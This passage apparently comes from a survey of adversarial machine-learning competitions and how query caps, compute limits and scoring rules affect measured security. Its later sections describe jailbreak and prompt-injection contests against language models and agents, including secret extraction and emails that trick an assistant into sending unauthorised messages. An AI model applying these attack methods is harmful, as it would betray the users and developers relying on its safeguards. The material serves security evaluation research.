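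So the tie-break acted as a cap set by another contestant. If the first perfect score had taken 9,982 calls, Kaspersky could have copied the detectors and still won. The effect also depended on a public leaderboard, because a team that can't see its rivals' totals doesn't know how many calls it can make without losing the tie-break.

The organisers' own testers had needed about 5,000 calls for a perfect score, even though they knew something about the detectors' internals, so CUJO AI considered the top three totals exceptionally good. Part of the gap may be because the testers weren't being ranked and had less reason to save calls. The 23-call gap between first and second place is even harder to interpret, because it is a third of the calls in one full submission and a single unlucky idea could have used that many.

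The team in last place averaged about 2,600 calls a day over six weeks, so it was probably running an automated search. It scored only three points, which shows that a large number of queries helps little without a good way of choosing them. The tie-break did nothing to restrain this team, which had no chance of a perfect score.

### When nobody ties

In the 2021 malware track, query totals had no effect on the top places. Contestants could score up to 300 points, from 50 programs and six detectors, and nobody came close. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) lists the query totals.

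| Place | Points | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 600 |
| 2 | 167 | 3,004 |
| 3 | 114 | 55,701 |
| 4 | 113 | 3,772 |
| 5 | 97 | 3,302 |

The third-place team beat the fourth by one point and used almost 15 times as many calls. When queries only break ties, a team with one more point ranks higher no matter how many queries it used. SECRET, which won again, used the fewest calls of these five teams but would have won however many it used.

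The number of calls also affected how secure the detectors looked. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers got past the best detectors in less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. The third-placed team made more than 60% of the calls in Ceschin and Botacin's list. Every failed attempt lowers the evasion rate, so one attacker who keeps failing can make a detector look much safer than it is.

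### Caps, tie-breaks and prices

A contest could also charge for queries by subtracting a small amount from the score for each one. MLSEC never did this, but its results help to show how the incentives would differ. If S is a team's score and q its number of queries, the three rules give it these aims:

hard cap: make S as large as possible with q ≤ N

tie-break: make S as large as possible, then q as small as possible

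price: make S − c · q as large as possible

Under a hard cap, queries don't affect a team's ranking as long as it stays within the budget. If the phishing track had capped calls at 5,000, Kaspersky could have collected scores from all seven detectors for about 700 pages and still submitted a full entry. It would have had no reason to keep its total down to 320 calls.

A tie-break on query count gives teams a reason to save queries only if they expect a tie. Ties are likely when several teams can reach the maximum score, as in the phishing track, and unlikely when the task is too hard for anyone to finish. The same rule can therefore lead teams to use very few queries in one track and tens of thousands in another.

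If each query deducts c = 0.01 points, it is worth sending only if it has more than a 1% chance of earning a point. Applied to the phishing results, this penalty would leave the top three teams in the same order, with 66.8, 66.6 and 63.9 points. The team that made 9,982 calls would drop from fourth place to eighth, with a score of about −30. At c = 0.2, the team that originally came seventh would win, with 36 points from 129 calls.

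These recalculations assume that everyone would have played the same way, which the Kaspersky team's change of plan makes doubtful. They do show that a penalty for each query requires the organisers to decide how many queries a successful evasion is worth. A tie-break avoids that decision by treating a point as worth more than any number of queries. A penalty better reflects the position of an attacker for whom each query adds to the cost or the risk of detection, but only if the organisers choose a sensible value.

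In 2022 the organisers removed all limits and stopped counting queries in the ranking. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 891,640 queries in the new face-recognition track and 78,214 in the phishing track, a load that made the systems unstable. In the face-recognition track the winner had sent the most queries, but in the phishing track the winner had not.

The phishing figures don't support attributing the heavy traffic to the rule change. The nine teams in 2021 made 123,116 calls, more than the 2022 total, and one team made 90% of those 2021 calls. The two years may also have counted requests differently.

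The task had also changed. *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024) describes the team's third-place entry, which scored 46 of 80 points. The team first tried the approach that had earned perfect scores a year earlier, but it got only 20 points because the organisers had retrained the detectors to resist it.

### What a query count leaves out

A query count covers only what a team sends to the contest's server. In 2020, SECRET had its own sandbox with the 2019 detectors installed. SECRET (2020) explains that the team tested altered programs there first to avoid wasting queries on ones that no longer worked. The team also guessed, correctly in many cases, that a program that fooled the old version of the organisers' detector would fool the new one.

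SECRET knew the second detector even better because the team had built it. It knew nothing about the remaining detector. The 741 queries therefore measure only what the team still had to learn from the server, and an outsider with the same skill would probably have needed more. CUJO AI advised future attackers to enter the defence track too, because it improved their chances. In 2021 the top two teams in the malware attack track were also the top two in the defence track.

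The runner-up in 2020 also began offline. Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* describes running the first attacks with the organisers' code, which included one detector that contestants could run locally. The author reports 378 queries, but Ceschin and Botacin's slides list 162 for second place. The difference did not affect the result, though it could have decided the winner in a tie.

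Attacks developed offline don't always work on the contest's detectors. Kaspersky also entered the 2021 malware track. Its team trained several models on a public malware dataset and found changes that fooled all of them, but five of the six contest detectors still recognised the altered programs. The team then had to query those detectors to learn what they responded to. It finished sixth, partly because some of its programs failed in the contest's sandbox.

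Counting queries per account can also miss those a contestant makes from another account. MRG Effitas had contestants log in through Google, partly to avoid dealing with people who register repeatedly to get around limits. But one person can have several Google accounts, so a team could explore with one and submit its final entry with another. None of the published write-ups suggests that anybody did this, but the temptation is greater when query counts break ties, because saving even a few queries can win the contest.

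Organisers could reduce these problems by reporting queries separately for each detector and leaving out any detector that a team built itself or could run locally. Entrants would still benefit from what they already knew. SECRET published its code after each contest and opened a website where anyone could test files against several detectors, so later entrants could practise without adding to their query totals.

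### Defences that remember queries

The 2018 contest had banned stateful defences, but MLSEC allowed them. The winning defence of 2020, PEberus from the Technical University of Braunschweig, included one. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team combined the stateful defence with several different classifiers and with checks for the semantic gap, the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what the program does.

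The stateful part was a nearest-neighbour check, which kept a record of earlier files and compared each new file with the most similar one. If an attacker sends a malicious program, sees it fail and then sends a slightly altered version, the new version will probably be close to the old one. The check can then flag it even if the change would have fooled the classifiers.

Lowering the similarity needed to trigger the nearest-neighbour check catches more altered malware, but it also flags more harmless programs, many of which share large amounts of code. The organisers accepted only detectors that flagged fewer than 1% of harmless files in a hidden test set, and false alarms from separate parts of a system can add up. If four checks each wrongly flag a different 0.25% of harmless files, and one alarm is enough to reject a file, the system fails the requirement. The nearest-neighbour check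 therefore had to require closer similarity, which let more altered malware through.

The limit was only as reliable as the test set. SECRET found that the 2020 detectors labelled most of the ordinary Windows system files it tried as malware. Kaspersky noticed the same problem in 2021, including with SECRET's winning defence. A stateful detector is especially hard to test this way because its answer for a file depends on earlier files.

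According to SECRET, attackers got past PEberus 65 times in 2020, compared with 165 times for SECRET's own detector and 270 for the organisers' detector.

These results don't show how much the nearest-neighbour check contributed, because nobody ran the same attacks on a version of the system without it. The tie-break may also have made the check less useful. It rewarded attackers for testing offline and sending few versions, which gave the check fewer similar files to compare.

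The detectors are also hard to compare because the attackers knew some better than others. Everyone knew the organisers' detector, and the most successful attackers had built the second one but had no inside knowledge of PEberus. The more the attackers knew about a detector, the more often they evaded it. PEberus may well have been the best detector, but some of its lead probably came from being the least familiar.

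Research on image classifiers has tested stateful defences in isolation. Blacklight, a defence from the University of Chicago, converts each image it receives into a short fingerprint, a set of values computed from randomised samples of the image. Similar images share many of these values, so the system flags a query when its fingerprint overlaps enough with an earlier one. An attacker can't work backwards from the values to find a change that would disrupt the fingerprint. The average search time doesn't grow with the number of stored images, which matters for a service that handles millions of queries.

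In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested a detector of the same name on several kinds of attack that normally need thousands of queries. It detected most of them within two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. When it rejected the queries it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues object to an earlier defence, Stateful Detection, because it cleared its memory after each alarm. An attacker with many accounts could carry on from a new one, and 78% to 100% of such attacks succeeded. Blacklight compares queries from all accounts and keeps its records after an alarm. But it has to clear them every day or two to save storage, so a patient attacker could spread an attack over a longer period.

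The designers ran these tests themselves, and attackers can adapt to such a defence. Li and colleagues simulated a very strong attacker who learned the exact gradient from every query and so needed few of them. Blacklight caught all the attacks modelled on one white-box method but only 81% of those modelled on another. Other researchers have since designed attacks to get past stateful defences. Blacklight isn't meant to stop attackers who search on a surrogate model, and Li and colleagues recommend combining it with other defences against them.

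The approach is harder to apply to malware. Blacklight works because an adversarial image has to stay close to the original, so the attacker's queries resemble one another. MLSEC required an altered program to behave like the original but set no limit on how much of the file could change. An attacker could rewrite most of a file between two queries, leaving few similarities for a nearest-neighbour check to detect.

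## What does a limit on the attacker's computation measure?

Query counts also leave out the work an attacker does between queries. An attack that computes gradients on eleven surrogate models needs far more computation than one that draws random noise, even if both send 1,000 queries. In a white-box contest, where attackers can run the model themselves, organisers who want to restrict attackers' effort have to limit computation directly.

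### Seconds, passes and money

Organisers can limit running time on particular hardware, count forward and backward passes, or cap the money spent on an attack. At NIPS 2017, Kurakin and colleagues allowed 500 seconds per batch of 100 images, or 5 seconds per image. Brendel and colleagues' 2018 limit came to 90 seconds per image on an Nvidia K80 graphics processor.

The 2018 limit of 90 seconds could leave much less time for the attack's own computation. At up to 40 milliseconds per answer, 1,000 queries sent one after another could take 40 seconds. If the model's time counted towards the limit, the attack had 50 seconds left for everything else, including its surrogates. However, the pictures had only about a twentieth as many pixels as the 299-by-299 images that common ImageNet classifiers took in 2017, so each pass through a surrogate took less computation.

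Most of the best attacks in 2017 ran close to the limit. Nine of the ten attacks that placed in the top five of their track had median times between 392 and 497 seconds per batch. The exception was the fourth-placed untargeted attack, by the team iwiwi, which had trained its attack network in advance. The attack took 76 seconds per batch and scored 76.9%, against the winner's 78.2%.

The other teams had to ration their time. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, noticed that undefended surrogates were usually fooled after three or four steps, so Huang's untargeted attack dropped them from later steps to concentrate on the hardened ones.

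An attack that overran its time on a batch lost points, and the organisers left it out when they scored the defences. Judging by the published scores, only 145 of the 156 attacks counted towards the defence ranking, so the other 11 must have crashed or run out of time at least once. A strong but slow attack might therefore have had no effect on that ranking.

Kurakin and colleagues set the limit to control how much computing they had to do, but the attacks accounted for little of it. Each of the 156 attacks ran once on 50 batches, which took at most 45 machine-days in total. Each of the 107 defences then had to classify the output of every attack, which could have taken up to 4,830 machine-days under the same limit. The organisers had 100 machines, so giving attacks ten times as long would have added at most about four days.

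How much computation a time limit allows depends on the hardware and on how efficient a team's code is. Counting passes through the network avoids this problem, but a pass through a large network takes more computation than one through a small network. A spending cap would account for both hardware and network size, but it needs an agreed price. If one team pays $2 for an hour on a GPU and another pays $1 for the same hardware, a $6 cap gives the first team three hours and the second team six.

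### The white-box contest of 2021

Tsinghua University's TSAIL group and Alibaba's security group ran a contest at CVPR 2021, separate from the transfer contest there, that limited both the number of passes through the model and the running time. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that entrants submitted attack programs that could use a model's scores and the gradients of any error function built from those scores. The programs could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

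An attack could make on average fewer than 100 backward passes and fewer than 200 forward passes per image, and every backward pass also used up one forward pass. The whole run had to finish within three hours on one V100, an Nvidia GPU. The organisers set these limits to save computation and compare attacks fairly. For reference, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD) with 100 steps per image, which took less than two hours. PGD starts from a random point near the original image and takes many small steps along the gradient.

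The first stage used 15 published defences, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The best 100 teams then faced 15 other models, which the organisers kept secret so that entrants couldn't tune attacks to them. The best 20 teams reached a final that used the same secret models with 10,000 images for each. All the defences used adversarial training, partly because models trained this way give deterministic answers and have gradients that an attack can compute.

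More than 1,600 teams entered. The score was the average share of images that the models mislabelled, including any they had got wrong before the attack.

| Place | Team | Final score | One way it used its passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | 51.104 | Dropped images that seemed hopeless |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | 50.961 | Tested each model briefly, then chose a strategy |
| 3 | S3L | 50.955 | Dropped images that resisted a larger change |
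| 4 | BorderLine | 50.895 | Chose better starting points |
| 5 | Kanra | 50.888 | Made many short attempts, then extended the best |
| 6 | BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | Reused changes found on other images |

The final consisted of 150,000 attacks, with 10,000 images for each of 15 models. First and sixth place were about 330 attacks apart, and fifth and sixth were one or two apart. Most of the attacks used random starting points, so another run might have changed the order of the closest teams.

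### Giving up on hard images

The pass limits applied to the average across images, so a program could use fewer passes on one image and more on another. S3L tested the models with PGD and estimated that about 50% of images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible. The remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find, and those images would decide the contest.

Suppose a program has an average budget of 100 backward passes per image. It spends ten on each easy image and ten on each impossible one before giving up. These make up nine tenths of the images, so they use 9 of the 100 passes in the average budget. The other 91 go to the remaining tenth of the images, which get 910 passes each. A program that treats every image alike would give them 100 each.

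It is difficult to recognise the impossible images early. S3L first attacked each image with a larger change than the rules allowed, for example twice the limit. If that failed, the program dropped the image; otherwise, it scaled the change back. S3L reports that this wrongly excluded about one image in 10,000.

The winners used the model's error instead, because an image on which the attack has barely raised the error is less likely to fool the model later. Their program made 17 attempts of 10 to 60 steps each. Completing all of them on every image would have required at least 170 backward passes per image.

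BalaBala2020 found a way to attack some images without any backward passes, by adding up the changes that had worked on other images and trying the total on new ones. As with iwiwi's trained network in 2017, work done on some images reduced the computation needed to attack others.

Starting points mattered even more. According to BorderLine, plain PGD scored 46.18 in the first stage, and 51.76 when the team added output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which first moves the image so that the model's scores change in a random direction. Three further refinements raised the score to 52.40. ODI alone gained 5.6 points, while 0.2 points separated the top six in the final.

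Dropping hard images makes sense for an attacker who wants as many successes as possible, such as a spammer with thousands of images. An attacker who needs one particular image to fool a model can't give up on it. The 2018 cap of 1,000 queries per image matched that second situation more closely, because attackers couldn't transfer unused queries to another image.

### When a hundred steps are too few

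A limit on computation can make a defence look better than it is, but the size of the error varies greatly between defences. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the method with which green hand won the contest and tests it on nearly 50 defences. It compares the method with PGD, PGD from ODI starting points, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the accuracy that three CIFAR-10 defences kept under attack.

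| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | ODI, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT, largest model with extra data | 66.75% | 66.06% | 65.88% | 65.78% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
| Manifold regularisation | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% |

A 100-step attack on ULAT, a form of adversarial training, brought its accuracy within one percentage point of the lowest measured. Adversarial interpolation did just as well under PGD, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy to little more than half of ULAT's. A contest that used only PGD would have ranked the two defences equal. Manifold regularisation had almost no robustness.

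Liu and colleagues give the total number of passes across 10,000 images, in millions. Dividing their figures by 10,000 gives the passes per image, which can be compared with the contest's limits.

| Defence | AutoAttack: forward / backward | Adaptive Auto Attack: forward / backward |
|---|---|---|
| ULAT | 5,120 / 1,290 | 449 / 220 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 3,000 / 850 | 1,121 / 552 |
| Manifold regularisation | 310 / 230 | 224 / 109 |
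| *Contest limit* | *200 / 100* | *200 / 100* |

AutoAttack used 13 times as many backward passes and 26 times as many forward passes on ULAT as the contest allowed. Many of the forward passes came from Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack needed far fewer passes against manifold regularisation because it stops working on an image once it has fooled the model. A robust model therefore takes the most computation to test, although the extra passes changed ULAT's result very little.

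The choice of attack hid the weakness of manifold regularisation much more than the limit on passes did. Attacks didn't need a much larger budget to break manifold regularisation. Adaptive Auto Attack exceeded the contest's limits by only about a tenth, and ODI lowered accuracy from 53% to 20% with the same 100 steps as PGD.

Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient masking explains the difference. They recorded which starting directions led to successful attacks. On most models, as expected, it helped to begin by lowering the score of the correct label and raising that of a wrong one. On manifold regularisation, the successful attacks started in the opposite direction, apparently because this took them out of a region where the gradient was misleading. Adaptive Auto Attack uses the directions that work in its first attempt more often in later ones. When Liu and colleagues reversed its choices,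 accuracy after 150 steps rose from 8% to 25%.

Adding steps to an attack helps less than improving its method. Against feature scattering, a defence that the contest also used in its first stage, PGD reduced accuracy to 54.6% after 100 steps and 53.0% after 500. With the adaptive starting directions, 500 steps reduced accuracy to 38.1%.

Sometimes the limit does affect the result. Against adversarial interpolation, ODI left 49% accuracy after 100 steps, and Adaptive Auto Attack needed more than five times the contest's backward passes to reduce that to 36%. An organiser could check for this by rerunning the best few attacks with ten times the budget. If the accuracies barely change, as with ULAT, the limit has saved money without changing the conclusion.

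### Is a slower attack a weaker threat?

Athalye and colleagues object to limiting an attacker's computation when evaluating a defence. They consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, and their own attacks used between 100 and 10,000. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both are equally easy to fool.

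Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues broke, shows that multiplying the attacker's computation by a constant factor can add little protection. The defence randomly switches off parts of the network. As with random resizing, the researchers averaged several gradients at each step, here ten, and they also corrected a numerical problem in the calculation. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attack could change each pixel value by about 8 out of 255. The randomness made each step take about ten times as much computation, but it did not remove the adversarial examples.

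Estimates of the computation an attack needs can also become outdated as soon as someone finds a better attack. PixelDefend cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, and its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system partly because of the computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided most of that computation by using an approximate gradient for the cleaning step. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed.

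*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) leaves running time out of its threat model because time depends more on the attacker's hardware than on the attack. It counts queries, which many commercial services limit. Its targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier needed 24,780 queries on average. This objection is a reason to measure computation in queries or passes rather than seconds, but it doesn't justify leaving computation unlimited.

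Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 defences for language models in 2025, assume an attacker with ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They make an exception for true cryptographic hardness. Adding ten bits to a secret key multiplies the work of trying every key by 1,024 but adds almost no work for the legitimate user. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours is not comparably hard to break.

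The opposing argument is based on what attackers stand to gain. Suppose a spammer earns a tenth of a cent from each altered picture that gets past a filter, and an hour on a GPU costs $1. A million pictures bring in $1,000. At one second per picture, the attack takes 278 GPU-hours, for a profit of about $720. At ten seconds per picture, it costs $2,780 and loses money. The extra time deters this spammer, even though the pictures are no harder to alter. It wouldn't deter someone who needs only one picture and can wait nine more seconds.

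### Attack cost as a measure of security

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) develops this economic argument for language models. It borrows the idea of a work factor from classical security, where the term means the computation needed to break a system. In the paper's example, an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, yet a test that allows ten attempts scores them as equally unsafe.

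They measure cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. For a language model with N parameters that processes L tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

FLOPs for one forward pass ≈ 2 · N · L

Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) puts gradient steps, queries to the target and calls to an attacker's own language model on the same scale, and the count doesn't depend on the GPU. A backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average FLOPs used on each, then find the number of FLOPs at which half succeed.

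The table gives this amount of computation in trillions of FLOPs for three attacks on requests from HarmBench, a public test set. GCG uses the target's gradients to build a string of tokens that it adds to the request. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. JailBroken applies ready-made templates, such as role play or an encoding that disguises the text. Each attack had at most ten steps. Tulu 3 has eight billion parameters, and its developers released a version from each stage of training.

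| Target model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |

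An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. By that measure, Tulu 3 was hardest to break after the first stage of safety-relevant training, and the two later stages together halved the computation needed. Measuring GCG alone would make the gap between the Qwen models look much larger, since the larger model takes 20 times as much computation to attack with GCG but less than three times as much with templates.

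Some of that 20-fold increase may have nothing to do with safety. A forward pass through a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as many FLOPs, so the attack would need more computation even if it took the same number of steps. If we measure resistance in FLOPs, this extra computation counts as resistance. But a real attacker who uses a company's model through its website doesn't pay for those operations directly.

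The entries marked "not reached" also depend on the ten-step limit. GCG had succeeded on 31% of requests by then, and Nasr and colleagues note that a standard GCG attack takes 500 steps. The attacks also take little compute in absolute terms. A GCG run over 200 requests took Ehghaghi and colleagues between 3 and 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, none of these differences is real security, though they could matter to someone who wants thousands of harmful answers and has little compute.

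Reuse weakens the economic argument further. An attacker who finds a string or image pattern that works many times can spread the computation needed to find it over all those uses, as iwiwi did with its trained network. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that strings optimised on one model sometimes worked on another, although they succeeded on only 15% of requests in the main transfer test.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

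Even people who reject an attack's required effort as a measure of security need some common limit when they compare attacks. For images, that limit is the size of the change. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for attacks on language models, points out that text has no natural equivalent, since an attacker can usually write almost anything. Researchers therefore limit the attacker's effort instead, but they measure it in different ways.

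Counting steps can be a badly misleading way to measure computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives the average computation per step for several attacks on Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. Generating a 256-token answer from the same model takes 3.8 trillion FLOPs, close to the formula's estimate of 4.1 trillion.

| Attack | Trillion FLOPs per step | Answers the attacker could generate instead |
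|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97 | 26 |
| BEAST | 220 | 58 |
| GCG | 330 | 87 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 1,400 | 368 |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 421 |

If a contest allowed every attack ten steps, AutoDAN could use 16 times as much computation as PAIR. Language models also give varying answers to the same prompt, so an attacker with a moderately good prompt can send it again. The computation needed for one more GCG step is enough to generate 87 more answers, any of which might be harmful.

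*AdversariaLLM*'s toolbox records queries, running time and FLOPs for every attack, and separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to generate answers with it. GCG uses most of its computation to find the prompt, while Best-of-N, which repeatedly tries a request with small random changes, uses most of its computation to generate answers. A limit on queries to the target would restrict Best-of-N severely but hardly affect a GCG attack that searches on a private copy.

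Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison if one team's code has errors. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting how GCG splits text into tokens raised its success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same algorithm and target. The CVPR organisers reduced a similar problem by having every entrant write attacks for one shared testing platform.

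## How do contests against language models set access and attempts?

Most contests against language models set no compute limit, because the entrants are people typing into a web page. Organisers decide what entrants can see, how often they can try and what they lose when an attempt fails.

The attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions the model should follow. An injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Many recent targets are agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions such as sending emails or editing files.

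| Contest | What attackers saw | Cap on attempts | Costs and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | The full prompt around their text, and the answer | 500 submissions a day, plus practice | Fewer points for longer prompts |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, red-teaming track | The model's weights | Five submissions a day during development | 48 hours on an A100 GPU for the smaller model; automated attacks only |
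| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | Answers after filtering | Ten guesses per secret | $20 of credit per team; 50 points per scored chat |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | How the defences worked and which steps had succeeded, but no answers | None stated | No penalty for failure |
| Agent red-teaming contest, 2025 | Responses of unnamed agents | None stated | Prizes for speed and number of successes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest, 2025 | The model's weights | None possible on private copies | Entrants' own hardware |
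| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, from late 2025 | The conversation so far, and responses of unnamed agents | None stated | One turn per attack |

### Which attempts to count

The organisers of HackAPrompt challenged more than 2,800 people to make a model output a specific phrase or reveal a hidden key. Entrants chose among three models and could test prompts on a practice page before submitting them. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 7.7% of the 560,161 practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83% of the 41,596 submitted ones. The models and tasks were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from people submitting prompts that had already worked.

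The daily cap covered only submissions, and it hardly mattered. All teams together submitted fewer prompts than the rules allowed one team to submit in nine days. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

The scoring penalised long prompts but not repeated attempts. In the organisers' example, a 500-token prompt that beat a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT earned 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points, where the 2 is a bonus for attacking ChatGPT. Someone with a working prompt therefore had a reason to keep trying shorter versions. Those extra attempts change the overall success rate but don't show how hard it was to succeed the first time.

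The same problem affects the agent contests that the company Gray Swan hosts on its website. It held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. It also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, based on user sessions instead of attempts.

Gray Swan's next large contest was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's 464 participants tried 271,588 attacks, asked for a verdict on 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. That is 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those judged. Participants could watch the agent respond before they asked for a verdict, so many failed attacks were never judged.

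Both contests hid the models' names. In the Arena, each participant saw a different set of pseudonyms, so nobody could pick the model with the weakest reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, which makes attack success rates easier to compare between models.

### Charging only for the final attack

The 2024 capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, did charge for attempts. Defenders received a language model whose instructions contained a secret of six letters and digits. They could add further instructions and two filters that changed or blocked the model's answers. Attackers tried to extract the secret through conversation. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, give the basic score for breaking a defence after n chats:

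score = max(0, 1,050 − 50 · n)

An attacker who succeeded in the first chat earned 1,000 points, and one who needed 21 chats earned nothing. The organisers added bonuses for the first teams to break a defence and reduced its value by 15% each time another team broke it.

This resembles a penalty per query, which MLSEC never imposed, but it applied only to the final evaluation. Before that, attackers could practise on the same defences, loaded with random secrets, without losing points. The penalty therefore rewarded reliable attacks more than quickly discovered ones. If one team's attack works in half of all chats and another's works in a tenth, the teams can expect about 950 and 605 points respectively, provided they recognise success at once, however many practice chats they needed.

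Practice drew on each team's $20 of credit, but this limit was loose. The 65 attacking teams held 137,063 chats, or about 2,100 each, so a chat cost less than a cent on average if no team received extra credit.

Each chat carried a 50-point penalty regardless of its length, so attackers had no reason to keep their scored conversations short. About 15% of successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones. Longer conversations may help, but attackers may also have continued the promising ones and abandoned the others.

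The limit of ten guesses per secret ruled out blind guessing, since a secret of six letters and digits has about 57 billion possible values. It gave less protection to defences that used decoys. One of the three winning defences planted five false secrets, so an attacker who had extracted all six strings could try each one. Some filters also responded differently when the true secret appeared in the text, so teams that noticed this could check a candidate without using a guess.

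Only 4% of the chats extracted a secret, and 30 of the 65 teams never succeeded. Yet at least one team broke each of the 44 defences.

### Feedback without answers

In LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft researchers helped to organise, attackers wrote an email to a simulated user whose AI assistant would read it, and tried to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. Attackers never saw the model's answer. According to *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the organisers returned up to five yes-or-no results for each submission: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email escaped detection, whether the assistant used its sending tool, whether the recipient was correct, and whether the content was correct.

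Such feedback is more useful than a single verdict because an attacker whose email triggers the tool but sets off a filter knows to work on the filter. The organisers also disclosed how each defence worked, but not the assistant's exact instructions or the name of the tool.

The goal of escaping detection conflicted with the goal of making the assistant use the tool. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails the defences detected made the assistant use it, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. About 3,000 of 371,000 submissions, or 0.8%, passed every step.

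The share of teams that eventually succeeded was much higher. When attackers also had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier. The share was 32% for a language model judging incoming emails and 17% for all the defences combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer this measure because a team may send hundreds of variations to one target and then reuse the result elsewhere.

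They also counted each team's submissions before its first success. Across all scenarios, teams needed an average of 89 submissions against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. TaskTracker looks for signs inside a model that its task has changed. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and many published query counts for image attacks also leave out failures. The counts varied widely. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948, almost twice the average, so a few persistent teams probably account for much of the average. A cap of a few hundred submissions would probably have made the judge look much stronger and changed the classifier's result less.

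For a second phase, the organisers improved several defences at once and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. Participants sent another 90,916 emails, but none got past all the defences combined when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. The defences also raised false alarms, which the attackers' results don't measure. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the challenge's defences on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, 10% were flagged as attacks by at least one defence.

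### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate per attempt doesn't determine what happens after many attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63.4% after 100. But a 1% success rate per attempt could also arise because the attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. In that case, the share of tasks broken would stay at 1% however many attempts were allowed.

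| What lies behind the 1% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task falls to 1% of attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| A tenth of tasks fall to 10% of attempts, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of tasks always fall, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, so it can't predict the result under a cap of 100. The first row shows the best result that independent attempts can achieve for a given average rate, because further attempts on a task add nothing once one has succeeded. People who learn from their failures can exceed that limit because their chance of success rises over successive attempts.

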